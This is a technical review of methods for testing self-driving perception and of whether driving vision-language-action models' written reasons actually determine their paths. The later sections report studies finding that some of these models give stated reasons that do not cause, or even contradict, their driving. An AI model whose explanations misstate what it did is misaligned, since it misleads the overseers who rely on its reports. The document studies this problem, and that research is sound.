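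The lidar and the movement are the main advances for perception testing. A sequence can expose errors that no single frame contains, such as the changing labels in the Tempe crash. However, Waymo presents the model as a test of its complete driving system. The simulated car might stop for the elephant even if its perception network labelled the animal a truck. To test perception, engineers would have to check the system's list of objects at every moment against the objects they put into the scene. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how closely failures in the simulation match those on the road.

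More ordinary scenes caused trouble later that year. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because some might drive into closed construction zones at speed, less than two months after recalling about 3,800 over flooded roads. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column on world models and roadworks, warns against simply blaming the world model. It notes that a car may enter a closed road through a perception fault, if it failed to recognise the signs, or a planning fault, if it recognised them but gave priority to another hazard.

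### What 3,000 pedestrians without a miss would prove

Suppose a detector finds every one of 3,000 generated pedestrians. Let $p$ be its chance of missing a pedestrian drawn at random from the generator. The chance of $n$ independent images without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

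For 3,000 images the bound is 0.1%, but it is valid only if the images are independent, and generated images often are not. If the engineers made 100 scenes with 30 seeds each, and whether the detector fails depends only on the scene, they have in effect run 100 tests and the bound is 3%. The purple coupe with its 16 backgrounds is an extreme case of the same problem.

The bound also applies only to the mix of pedestrians the generator produces. Suppose one generated pedestrian in 10,000 is pushing a bicycle at night, and the detector misses half of such pedestrians. A set of 3,000 images has a 74% chance of containing none of them. On a road beside a cycle path, one pedestrian in 100 might be pushing a bicycle at night. The detector would then miss at least 0.5% of the pedestrians there, five times the bound.

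Engineers can partly correct for this by measuring the miss rate $m_g$ separately for each group $g$ and weighting it by the group's share $q_g$ of the pedestrians on the road in question:

$$P(\text{miss on the road}) = \sum_g q_g\, m_g$$

This requires a count of who uses the road, a list of groups that leaves nobody out, and miss rates that carry over from generated to real images. It also requires many more images. Dividing 3,000 images evenly among 30 groups leaves 100 per group, and finding no misses in a group's 100 images only bounds its miss rate at 3%.

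Such a test cannot reliably detect very rare failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car at a crossroads with random errors in its sensor readings, but no images. In one scenario they needed 707.2 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions, or about one in 690,000. A set of 3,000 runs would have had a 0.4% chance of including a collision. To bound a failure rate at that level, engineers would need about two million tests without a failure, which at SCROD's 50 seconds per image would take one graphics chip more than three years. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate collision-causing errors directly, much as Zarei and colleagues steered their images. Such a search finds failures far sooner, but its tests are no longer random draws, so the 3/n rule does not apply if it finds none.

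## Reading a perception network through a vision-language model

Generated scenes can show engineers that a detector misses crouching people in dark clothes, but not whether the encoder or the head is at fault. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell encoder errors from head errors by translating the encoder's internal numbers into those of a vision-language model. The team tested the method on a classifier of everyday photographs, not on a car's detector.

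The vision-language model is CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP turns the image into a list of 512 numbers and the caption into another list of 512. OpenAI trained it on pairs of images and captions so that the two lists in a pair point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if they point the same way. CLIP does not generate text or images, so the core of this method is not generative AI. SemaLens, a later proposal that builds on the method, adds generation.

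### A map from one network to the other

The network under test, ResNet18, also condenses a photograph into 512 numbers before its head chooses a label. They have no assigned meaning and do not correspond one by one to CLIP's. Hu and colleagues therefore fitted an affine map, which multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix $M$ and adds a fixed list of numbers $d$:

$$r(z) = Mz + d$$

Here $z = f_{enc}(x)$ is the encoder's output for image $x$. To find $M$ and $d$, the software runs $N$ training images through both networks and minimises the average squared difference between the mapped numbers and CLIP's own numbers $g(x)$:

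$$\min_{M,d}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert M f_{enc}(x) + d - g(x)\rVert^2$$

Nobody has to label the images with concepts, because CLIP supplies the target for each one.

Once the encoder's output is in CLIP's space, engineers can compare it with words. For the concept "metallic", the software runs several captions that mention metallic things through CLIP and averages the results into one list, $c_{metallic}$. It does the same for "ears". The comparison "metallic > ears" is true for an image if

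$$\cos\big(r(z),\, c_{metallic}\big) > \cos\big(r(z),\, c_{ears}\big)$$

An engineer would expect this to be true for a photograph of a truck. But the comparison is only relative, so one of the two concepts usually scores higher even if the photograph shows neither.

### Semantic heatmaps

A semantic heatmap is a grid of such comparisons. Hu and colleagues used 18 concepts, including "wheels", "tall", "wet" and "horns", which gives 18 × 18 = 324 cells. Each cell shows how often the concept in its row beat the concept in its column over a group of images. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, the grid doesn't show where anything is in the picture. The 324 cells contain only 153 distinct pairs, because "ears > metallic" is the reverse of "metallic > ears" and comparing a concept with itself is pointless.

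The photographs came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes: truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, equine, deer, frog and bird. ResNet18 labelled 96.7% of the 5,000 test images correctly. For trucks it labelled correctly, most cells matched expectations, with "wheels" and "metallic" usually ranking above animal features. The exceptions included "metallic > tail" and several comparisons involving "text", so the encoder's numbers seemed to contain little information about the writing on trucks.

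### How the method assigns an error to the encoder or the head

Suppose ResNet18 labels a photograph of a truck "car". The software then proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the photograph directly to CLIP and scores ten captions, one per class, such as "An image of a truck". If the truck caption does not score highest, it sets the photograph aside, because CLIP cannot serve as a reference.
2. It runs the photograph through ResNet18's encoder, maps the result into CLIP's space and scores the same ten captions again.
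3. If "truck" wins again, the encoder's output contained enough information to identify a truck. The software records a head error.
4. If another caption wins, the software records an encoder error. It does so even if the head is also at fault, since a changed encoder would need a new head anyway.

ResNet18 mislabelled 28 of the 502 test trucks. CLIP also mislabelled 6 of these, and the method assigned 8 of the other 22 errors to the encoder and 14 to the head. Over all ten classes, it set aside 18 errors and assigned 61 of the rest (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head. The team also made adversarial versions of the test images by changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. ResNet18 got all of these wrong, and the method assigned 93% of the errors to the encoder.

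Knowing whether an error comes from the encoder or the head would help engineers choose a repair. ResNet18's head is a single layer that they can retrain with little compute, while an encoder error may require new images and much more training.

To find out which concepts were involved, Hu and colleagues subtracted the heatmap for misclassified trucks from the one for correctly classified trucks. The average difference was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors, which they take as a sign that encoder errors violate more of the expected comparisons. But the heatmaps for these errors rest on 8 and 14 photographs. If a comparison held for 80% of all trucks, random groups of 8 and 14 would differ from that figure by about 0.12 and 0.09 on average, so chance could explain most of both results. Some cells differed by as much as 0.45, mainly those involving "wheels" and "text", and engineers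 could test on new photographs whether these two concepts are involved in the errors.

### Testing the verdicts with planted faults

The rule assumes that CLIP is right and that the map is accurate. CLIP labelled 98.8% of the test images correctly, but Hu and colleagues report that its accuracy was only 14.8% under changes in brightness, which cars encounter at dusk and in tunnels. The map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers on the test images. When the map is wrong about a photograph, the software is likely to attribute the fault to the encoder.

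The team checked the verdicts by planting faults in ResNet18, replacing some of its weights with random numbers.

| Where the team planted faults | Errors assigned to the encoder | Errors assigned to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original network) | 61 | 84 |
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| In the head | 101 | 4,571 |
| In one block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method named the right part for 91% of the errors in the second row and 98% in the third, which supports it. The third row also gives an estimate of how often the map misleads. The encoder was unchanged there, so at most 61 of the 101 encoder verdicts can concern photographs that the original network got wrong. The other 40 or more verdicts were wrong, because the original head had labelled those photographs correctly from the same encoder output. These wrong verdicts affected only about 1% of the photographs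 the network normally handles, but the map may well be less accurate on the unusual ones that cause errors.

In the last row, the method attributed 72% of the errors to the head, although the fault was in the encoder. The damage may have shifted the encoder's output in a way that CLIP could still interpret after mapping but the head, trained on undamaged output, could not. Engineers could repair such a fault by retraining either part, so "encoder error" and "head error" are less distinct than they sound. The method's attribution for a single truck is best treated as a hypothesis about where to look for the fault first.

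### False alarms on the road

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor from the heatmaps. For each label, they made one heatmap from correctly classified images and another from misclassified ones. When ResNet18 labels a new image, the monitor computes the image's grid of comparisons and raises an alarm if the grid overlaps more with that label's heatmap for errors than with its heatmap for correct classifications. They argue that CLIP itself is too slow for this, but the monitor needs only the linear map, which adds one matrix multiplication per image.

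In their introduction, they give an accuracy of about 80% for detecting both adversarial images and ordinary errors. Suppose a car's perception network is wrong on 20 of every 1,000 frames, and a monitor is right 80% of the time on both wrong and correct frames. It catches 16 of the 20 errors, but it also raises an alarm on 20% of the 980 correct frames, which makes 196 false alarms. In general, if $p$ is the share of wrong frames, $s$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $c$ the share of correct frames that it leaves alone, the chance that an alarm is justified is

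$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

With these figures, 16 out of 212 alarms are justified, or 7.5%. At 30 frames per second, the monitor would raise more than six alarms a second, more than 90% of them false. For half the alarms to be justified while the monitor still catches the same share of errors, it would have to raise no alarm on 98.4% of correct frames.

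The detailed results for ordinary errors are also worse than the 80% figure suggests. Overall, 16.3% of errors were caught and 95.1% of correct images were left alone. Within individual classes, 50% to 100% of errors were caught, so 16.3% cannot be the average across classes, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The test set contained only about 41 errors, or about four per class.

| Monitor, per 1,000 frames with 20 wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Justified alarms |
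|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right on both kinds | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Overall figures for ordinary errors | 3 | 48 | 6% |
| Figures for images labelled "truck" | 16 | 382 | 4% |

Such a monitor could still help sort recordings after a drive. In the first row, a reviewer who checks the 212 flagged frames finds 16 errors, compared with about 4 in 212 frames picked at random.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

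An accurate map shows what can be worked out from the encoder's output, which may differ from what the network uses. The map can therefore include a concept the network never learned. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number $t$, 1 for trucks and 0 for animals, and CLIP's score for "wheels" is 0.3 for photographs of trucks and 0.1 for photographs of animals. The least-squares fit, $0.2t + 0.1$, reproduces CLIP's wheel scores perfectly, although the encoder has no separate feature for wheels. An engineer could discover this by editing the wheels out of a truck photograph. CLIP's score would probably fall, but the mapped score would stay at 0.3 as long as $t$ did not change.

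Even if the encoder represents wheels, the head may not use that information. The map takes only the encoder's output, so two networks with the same encoder and different heads have the same mapped scores for every image. One head might label trucks by their wheels and the other by their rectangular shape, and no comparison such as "wheels > tail" could distinguish the two heads. This matters for the case study because ResNet18's encoder was trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with many more classes, and probably represents plenty of information that a ten-class head doesn't need.

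Researchers know this problem from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, warns that a probe may detect information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites experiments in which removing information about a property from a network's internal numbers often left its predictions unchanged.

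A network can also use a concept that probes can barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the last layers, probes could accurately read the count from the parts of those layers' output that represented the objects, but replacing those parts had little effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the parts representing the objects, yet replacing them could change the answer. A network may therefore use a concept even if it is missing from a semantic heatmap.

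### Erasing a concept

To find out whether a network uses a concept, engineers can remove it and run the rest of the network. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, added this step to the CLIP map. They map the encoder's output $z$ into CLIP's space, giving $e = r(z)$, and remove the part that points along the concept. If $c$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and is at right angles to the other concepts, the result is

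$$e' = e - (c \cdot e)\,c$$

A second learned map takes $e'$ back into the network's own space, where the original head produces a new label. If the label changes, the head depended on something the procedure removed.

Canizales and colleagues also searched for combinations of concepts. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the label, and an abductive explanation is a smallest set that preserves the label when everything else on the concept list is removed. For some photographs of ships, the classifier still gave the label "ship" when "harbour" was the only concept kept. That would warn a safety engineer that the classifier might also label other things in a harbour as ships.

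The result depends on whether the procedure removes the named concept and little else. In one check, the researchers trained a separate detector for wheels on the vision network's own numbers. On pictures with wheels, its average output was 0.92 before any change, 0.79 after they erased "wheels" and mapped the result back, and 0.84 after they erased the unrelated concept "ears". Most of the information about wheels therefore remained, so an unchanged label would not have shown that the network ignored them. A changed label can also mislead if mapping the numbers into CLIP's space and back distorts them. For VGG19, an older network whose encoder outputs 4,096 numbers, mapping them to CLIP's 512 and back raised the average score for "wings" from 0.003 to 0.33 with no concept erased.

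Some explanations look odd, such as one for ships that combined "boat", "sea", "wreck" and "sausage". The classifier may rely on something irrelevant, or the direction that CLIP associates with "sausage" may represent something else in these pictures. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of implausible explanations for VGG19 may come from the map rather than the network. Engineers could check this by erasing random directions of the same size and counting how often the label changes.

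### Evidence from driving scenes

Canizales and colleagues used RIVAL10 and satellite images, so neither study of the CLIP map involved driving. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used street scenes, but it examined question-answering VLMs small enough to run in a car rather than a detector. The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way a bicycle faced, and then trained linear probes on every layer of six models.

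They distinguish two kinds of failure that resemble encoder and head errors. In a perceptual failure, the information does not reach the model's last layer in a form a linear probe can read. In a cognitive failure, the probe can read the information there, but the model still answers wrongly. When they asked InternVL3.5 which indicator was flashing on a truck 5 metres ahead, it did little better than guessing, while a probe on its last layer was almost always right, which makes this a cognitive failure.

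The researchers also tested whether the probes' directions affected the models' outputs. When they shifted a model's internal numbers along the direction for "no person", the model's description of a street no longer mentioned the man crossing it, and the rest of the description remained mostly accurate. Similar changes worked for the number of objects and for left and right, but not for the direction in which a pedestrian or bicycle was heading. Where the changes worked, they are better evidence that the models use these directions than a probe's accuracy alone, at least for these models and images.

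In all six models, probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres but less reliably at 30 to 50. Most of this loss arose in the vision encoder. CLIP would probably have similar trouble with distant pedestrians, although the study did not test it as a reference for another network.

A car's detector would also need a different kind of map. Hu and colleagues' encoder averages its features over the whole picture, which works for a photograph of one truck. For the woman between the two vans, this would mix her features with those of the vans, the road and the man on the pavement. Engineers would have to map the features at her position and compare them with CLIP's features for a small crop of the image. If the mapped features scored high for "person" while the head's scores there stayed low, that would suggest that the error arose in the head. Lidar adds two difficulties. CLIP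 accepts only images and text, and *TRIM* notes that the early layers of a lidar detector's encoder reveal more about its errors than the last ones, where Hu and colleagues attached their map.

Zimmermann and colleagues built a similar monitor for object detectors, which predicts missed people in photographs. It converts features from several scales of YOLOv8 and from a general vision network into lists of 64 numbers each, and treats a large angle between the lists as a sign of a miss. Unlike the CLIP map, it has no named concepts, but it was trained on labelled examples of the detector's failures, so it may be better at warning of them.

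### SemaLens and the role of generation

In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose SemaLens, which combines the CLIP map with other tools. They call their work a "research idea paper" and report no measured results. SemaLens has four parts, for monitoring, generating test images, measuring test coverage and debugging. The debugging part is essentially the method of Hu and colleagues.

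In their monitoring example, an experimental NASA rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model first rewrites this requirement in several more precise versions, and a person picks the one that matches the intended meaning. Other software turns that version into a formula in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. CLIP then scores each camera image against captions for "on the path" and "cone reached", and a caption counts as true if its score is above 0.4. In a short sequence of images, the monitor confirms the requirement from the third image onward.

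CLIP works directly on the camera images, without using the rover's own perception network. The monitor could therefore report that the rover had reached the cone even if the rover's detector had missed it. The fixed threshold of 0.4 also comes with no error rate. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes a different monitor, for temporal requirements, that does provide one. It estimates safety-relevant quantities from images and uses its errors on earlier data to set a margin, so that its bounds hold in a chosen share of cases. The margins held on real driving data from Waymo. Such guarantees generally require new scenes to resemble the earlier ones, and they do not explain why a perception network made an error.

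To measure coverage, SemaLens would count how many test images show each feature of the operational design domain, such as rain or a person pushing a bicycle. An image counts if CLIP's score for that feature exceeds a threshold. Engineers could compute the score from the image itself or, through the map, from the perception network's encoding of it. If only 3 of 10,000 frames exceeded the threshold for "person pushing a bicycle at night", they would know to collect more frames of that kind.

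Engineers could also generate more images. SemaLens would use a text-guided diffusion model to produce images that meet a written requirement, and then vary features such as the weather. These images would need the same checks as those from other generators. CLIP could score whether each image shows what the engineers asked for, but some diffusion models use CLIP's own text encoder for guidance. If CLIP represents "a person pushing a bicycle" poorly, such a model may draw the wrong thing and CLIP may still score it highly, so people would have to inspect a sample.

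## Driving models that state reasons for what they do

The methods so far all add something to a perception network, such as a heat map, an image generator or a commentary by a second model. A driving VLA needs no such addition, because the same model chooses the car's path and writes about the scene. Most driving VLAs write the text first, so an engineer might read "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then see the car stop. These are end-to-end models without a separate perception network, so tests of their text concern the whole chain from image to path. The tests are still relevant to perception, because the text usually names something the model has recognised in the scene.

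### How one model produces text and a path

Nvidia, the chip company, described its model Alpamayo-R1 in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A vision encoder turns images from several cameras into tokens, and a language model combines them with the car's recent motion and writes a short sentence. The sentence gives a decision and its cause, for example "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A smaller network, the action expert, then draws the path as 64 pairs of numbers, one for every tenth of a second. Each pair holds an acceleration and a curvature, meaning how sharply the car turns. Like a diffusion model, the action expert starts from random noise, which it turns into a plan in ten steps:

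$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\, v(a_t, o, r)$$

Here $a_t$ is the unfinished plan, $o$ stands for the images and the car's recent motion, $r$ is the sentence, and $v$ is the correction the network has learned to make. Nvidia reports that the whole process takes 99 milliseconds in a test car.

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model to produce both the reasoning and the car's movements. It adds 2,048 tokens to the model's vocabulary, each standing for a short movement with a change in position and heading. The model first writes its reasoning and then picks movement tokens one at a time, based on the images, the car's speed, a driving instruction such as "turn left" and everything it has written so far. In simple scenes it writes a fixed phrase instead of reasoning. One early model the paper cites is LINGO, with which the British company Wayve helped establish the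 idea of a model that comments on its own driving.

Both designs let the text influence the path, but neither requires it to. The correction $v$ receives the images as well as the sentence, so training can produce a network that relies on the images and gives the sentence little or no weight.

### Why developers offer the text as transparency

According to Nvidia, the advantages of written reasoning include human-readable reasons for decisions and the chance to cross-check the reasoning while the car drives. Nvidia argues that the text should be a working part of the model as well as an aid to interpretation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also credits these models with clear advantages in interpretability, but lists aligning the written reasoning with the car's control as an unsolved problem, and without that alignment the text doesn't explain the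 driving.

Developers can also cite better driving. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and note that functional reasoning need not be faithful.

*TacitVLA* (2026) shows that a model can act well without using the reasons it writes. The network that chooses its actions never receives the text written for the current step, yet the model succeeded as often as a version whose network did, and more often than one trained without written reasoning. Learning to write reasons had improved the model's internal numbers, which improved its actions. *AUGUstus* (2026), a driving VLA that its developers have run in a real vehicle, outputs the path before the text to save time. The text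 therefore cannot have caused the path and is a post-hoc explanation, even though the same model produces both.

### Editing the reasons

When the text does come first, researchers can test its influence by changing it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean university KAIST did this with four driving VLAs: Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They altered the text each model wrote, put it back and had the model draw a new path from the same images.

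They altered the text in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with an equal length of dots, replaced the decision with one from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision into a different one, or negated it with a fixed template. For example, they negated the sentence about the crosswalk by stating that the path ahead was clear and there was no need to stop.

A path may also shift because the wording is unfamiliar, even if the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and subtracted the shift that the paraphrase caused:

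$$\Delta = D(\text{path after the edit},\, \text{original path}) - D(\text{path after the paraphrase},\, \text{original path})$$

$D$ is the average distance in metres between matching points on two paths. The shift caused by blanking out the camera images serves as a reference for judging whether other shifts are large. The table shows results for 349 recorded driving events, except for ORION, which was tested on 799 scenes from another dataset.

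| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m | 0.18 m |
| Text replaced with dots | 0.44 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m | 0.19 m |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 0.02 m |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | −0.02 m |
| Decision negated | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m | 0.11 m |
| Cameras blanked (no paraphrase subtracted) | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m | 2.41 m |

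AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with the wrong content. For AutoVLA, this is possibly because it always had some text before the path during training, so missing text is itself an unusual input. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted most to the content. Rewriting the decision moved its path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras.

Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 have the same design. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released R1 learned only by imitating examples, while 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward depended partly on whether the path matched the text, which probably explains why the content of the text affects 1.5 more than R1.

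Yet deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text changed its path hardly more than paraphrasing the text did. The model can therefore produce nearly the same path without its stated reason, although a false reason can disturb it. This makes it hard to regard the original reason as the cause of the original path.

Comparing the effect of changing the text with that of blanking the cameras may understate the text's influence. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the signals, while a changed sentence may only require passing a truck on the other side, which might shift the path by a metre or two. Comparing the measured shift with the shift the new sentence requires would be more informative. $D$ also measures only how far the path moved, so a path that moved 0.64 metres may not have moved in the direction the new text requires.

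A model can be right to ignore false text. If a language model has rewritten "stop for the pedestrian" as "the path is clear" and the pedestrian is still in the image, a safe car should stop. A weak response to edited text is therefore evidence that the text doesn't explain the driving, but not necessarily that the driving is unsafe.

### Left, right and the removed truck

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their paths. For scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, they checked which side of the car's starting line the path ended on.

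| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 46% | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 49% | 0.27 m |
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes | 93% | 7.06 m |

The two Alpamayo models ended on the stated side no more often than chance would predict. AutoVLA's figures come from a different dataset, but on the events used for the Alpamayo models, it also ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes.

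The endpoint is a crude measure for small manoeuvres. Most of the paper's examples of Alpamayo's text describe a "nudge", a slight move around an obstacle. A car that nudges left around a van and then returns to its lane may end up anywhere relative to its starting line, especially if the road bends. Some of Alpamayo's apparent contradictions may therefore be correct manoeuvres. AutoVLA's seven-metre gap suggests that its scenes included many real turns, which are easier to score. But the measure would have to fail very often to produce a result no better than chance, and Manalu and colleagues also show individual scenes where Alpamayo's text and path clearly disagree.

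AutoVLA's result looks much better, but it doesn't show that the path follows the text. Negating the decision in AutoVLA's text moved its path by only 0.04 metres more than a paraphrase did. The text and path more likely agree because AutoVLA receives an instruction such as "turn left" with the images, and both can follow it without either influencing the other. An auditor who checked only whether the text matched the driving would rate AutoVLA highly but learn little about why it turned.

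In another experiment, the researchers edited every frame to remove objects that a model's text had named as a reason, such as a stopped truck. Software located and outlined each object, people corrected the outlines, and a diffusion model called ObjectClear filled in the background. The team chose ObjectClear after five people rated three removal methods and gave it 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for the next best. It scored higher mainly because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare, and a truck's shadow could still reveal the truck. The team edited the images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

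The models then wrote new text and drew new paths. None of the new texts treated the removed object as still present or relevant. These driving VLAs therefore use the images when they write about objects, unlike several of the VLMs tested in DriveBench, which answered much the same with and without an image.

But the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original text described nudging right because a truck was blocking the left side of the lane. Without the truck, the text described nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the pairs by eye but do not report how many disagreed, so the experiment does not show how common such mismatches are.

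### CausalDriveBench and the green light

A model can name a real object and still be wrong about whether it matters. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by sorting the visible things in a scene into three groups. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and another car is parked on the right. The green light is "active" because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is "dormant" because she has no effect now but would if she stepped into the road. The parked car is a "distractor" because it has no plausible influence.

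The benchmark's 7,285 questions about such scenes cover what is affecting the car and how it would behave if something changed. A language model drafted the causal diagrams behind the questions, then people reviewed every diagram and corrected 46% of them. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with the official answer to three.

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs. The best, Nvidia's general VLM Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. Some of these low scores reflect poor formatting, because answers the software could not read counted as wrong.

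The errors most relevant to perception concern distractors, which are conspicuous objects that are irrelevant to the car's behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 17% of yes-or-no questions about whether an object was a distractor, while Cosmos-Reason-2 correctly answered 70%. Both build on Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason models, so Alpamayo's training for driving may have damaged this ability. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward for matching text and path, which may favour stock explanations of ordinary driving, but they did not retrain a model to test this. If a model makes the same errors in the text it writes while driving, it could describe a parked car accurately but wrongly give it as the reason for slowing down.

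The researchers also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the models' scores on the questions and the accuracy of their paths. UniDrive-VLA produced the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. The comparison shows that an accurate path is no evidence of a good grasp of causes, and vice versa. However, thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and comparing models cannot show whether any one model's path depends on its text.

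To test directly whether the text influences the path, Chembu and colleagues inserted five invented rationales into a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. The rationales called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5 drew practically the same path for all five, even when the researchers also hid the images and the car's recent motion, leaving the text as its only information about the scene. They conclude that its path generator never reads the rationale.

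This seems to contradict the KAIST study, in which changes to the content of Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path by about half a metre. Most of the difference probably comes from the design of the experiments:

| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 events, up to three runs each | One |
| Source of the images | Nvidia's own driving dataset, in the format Alpamayo expects | nuScenes, a different dataset |
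| Inserted text | The model's own sentence with a changed decision | Five invented rationales |
| Measurement | Metres, minus the effect of a paraphrase | Visual comparison of plotted paths |

The size of the shift may vary widely between paths, even though the average is 0.64 metres. If one path in five moved by 3.2 metres and the others stayed where they were, the average would be the same, and a scene picked at random would show no effect four times out of five. A shift of half a metre is also easy to overlook on a plot of a path that is tens of metres long. At an open junction with a green light, the text may also have little effect on the path because the images and the car's speed already largely determine it.

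These differences do not explain why the text had no effect even when it was the only information left. Either Alpamayo-1.5 draws a default path when its other inputs are missing, or the inserted text did not reach the action expert in a usable form. The KAIST team guarded against the second problem by first putting each model's own unedited text back through the same procedure, so their study is the better guide to Alpamayo-1.5 in general. It indicates that the text has a small influence. Chembu and colleagues' probe shows only that the influence was too small to see in one scene. Both studies found that Alpamayo-1.5 draws nearly the same path when the text is missing altogether.

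### Training a model to act on its own text

If ordinary training leaves the text and the path loosely connected, developers can reward the model for connecting them more closely. Foutter and colleagues first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often produced more accurate paths even where an annotator found its text no better, so training for better driving had not reliably improved the explanations.

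They then trained a planner that writes a scene description, a justification and a short decision before it draws a path. A second model, which they named Pinocchio, estimates whether each of five links in this chain is consistent:

- the description with the image
- the justification with the description
- the decision with the justification
- the path with the decision
- the path with the justification

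The fifth link is there to catch a path that fits a short decision such as "keep lane" but not the reason given for it. During training, the planner earned a reward for staying close to the human driver's path and for each link that Pinocchio rated as consistent:

$$\text{reward} = -\,(\text{path error}) + \sum_{\text{links}} \log c(\text{link})$$

Here $c$ is the probability Pinocchio assigns to a link being consistent. The full reward also includes a term for following the required text format. The table gives results for about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, which was not in the training data.

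| What the training rewarded | Path error | Description fits the image | Path fits the justification | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitation | 6.12 m | 48% | 43% | 28% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 52% | 59% | 43% |
| Agreement with reference explanations | 4.28 m | 77% | 65% | 58% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's ratings | 4.32 m | 69% | 71% | 61% |

The new reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but it also increased the path error by about 4%. The gain was only 4 points compared with rewarding agreement with reference explanations, and the descriptions fitted the images less often. Pinocchio was less accurate at judging descriptions than at judging paths, so the planner may have inherited this weakness.

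The experiment depends almost entirely on Google's model Gemini, which labelled Pinocchio's training examples and also judged the final results in the table. A planner that learned Gemini's mistakes would therefore score well for them. The researchers checked Gemini against four human annotators on 100 outputs, and it agreed with their majority on 87–95% of the clear cases, depending on the link. This agreement is reassuring about ordinary outputs, but less so about outputs from a planner trained to produce text that Pinocchio accepts.

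Gemini also produced and judged the hardest test. It added hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 street scenes, then assessed whether each planner's text and path responded properly. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave both a fitting reason and a fitting path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes, five compared with three.

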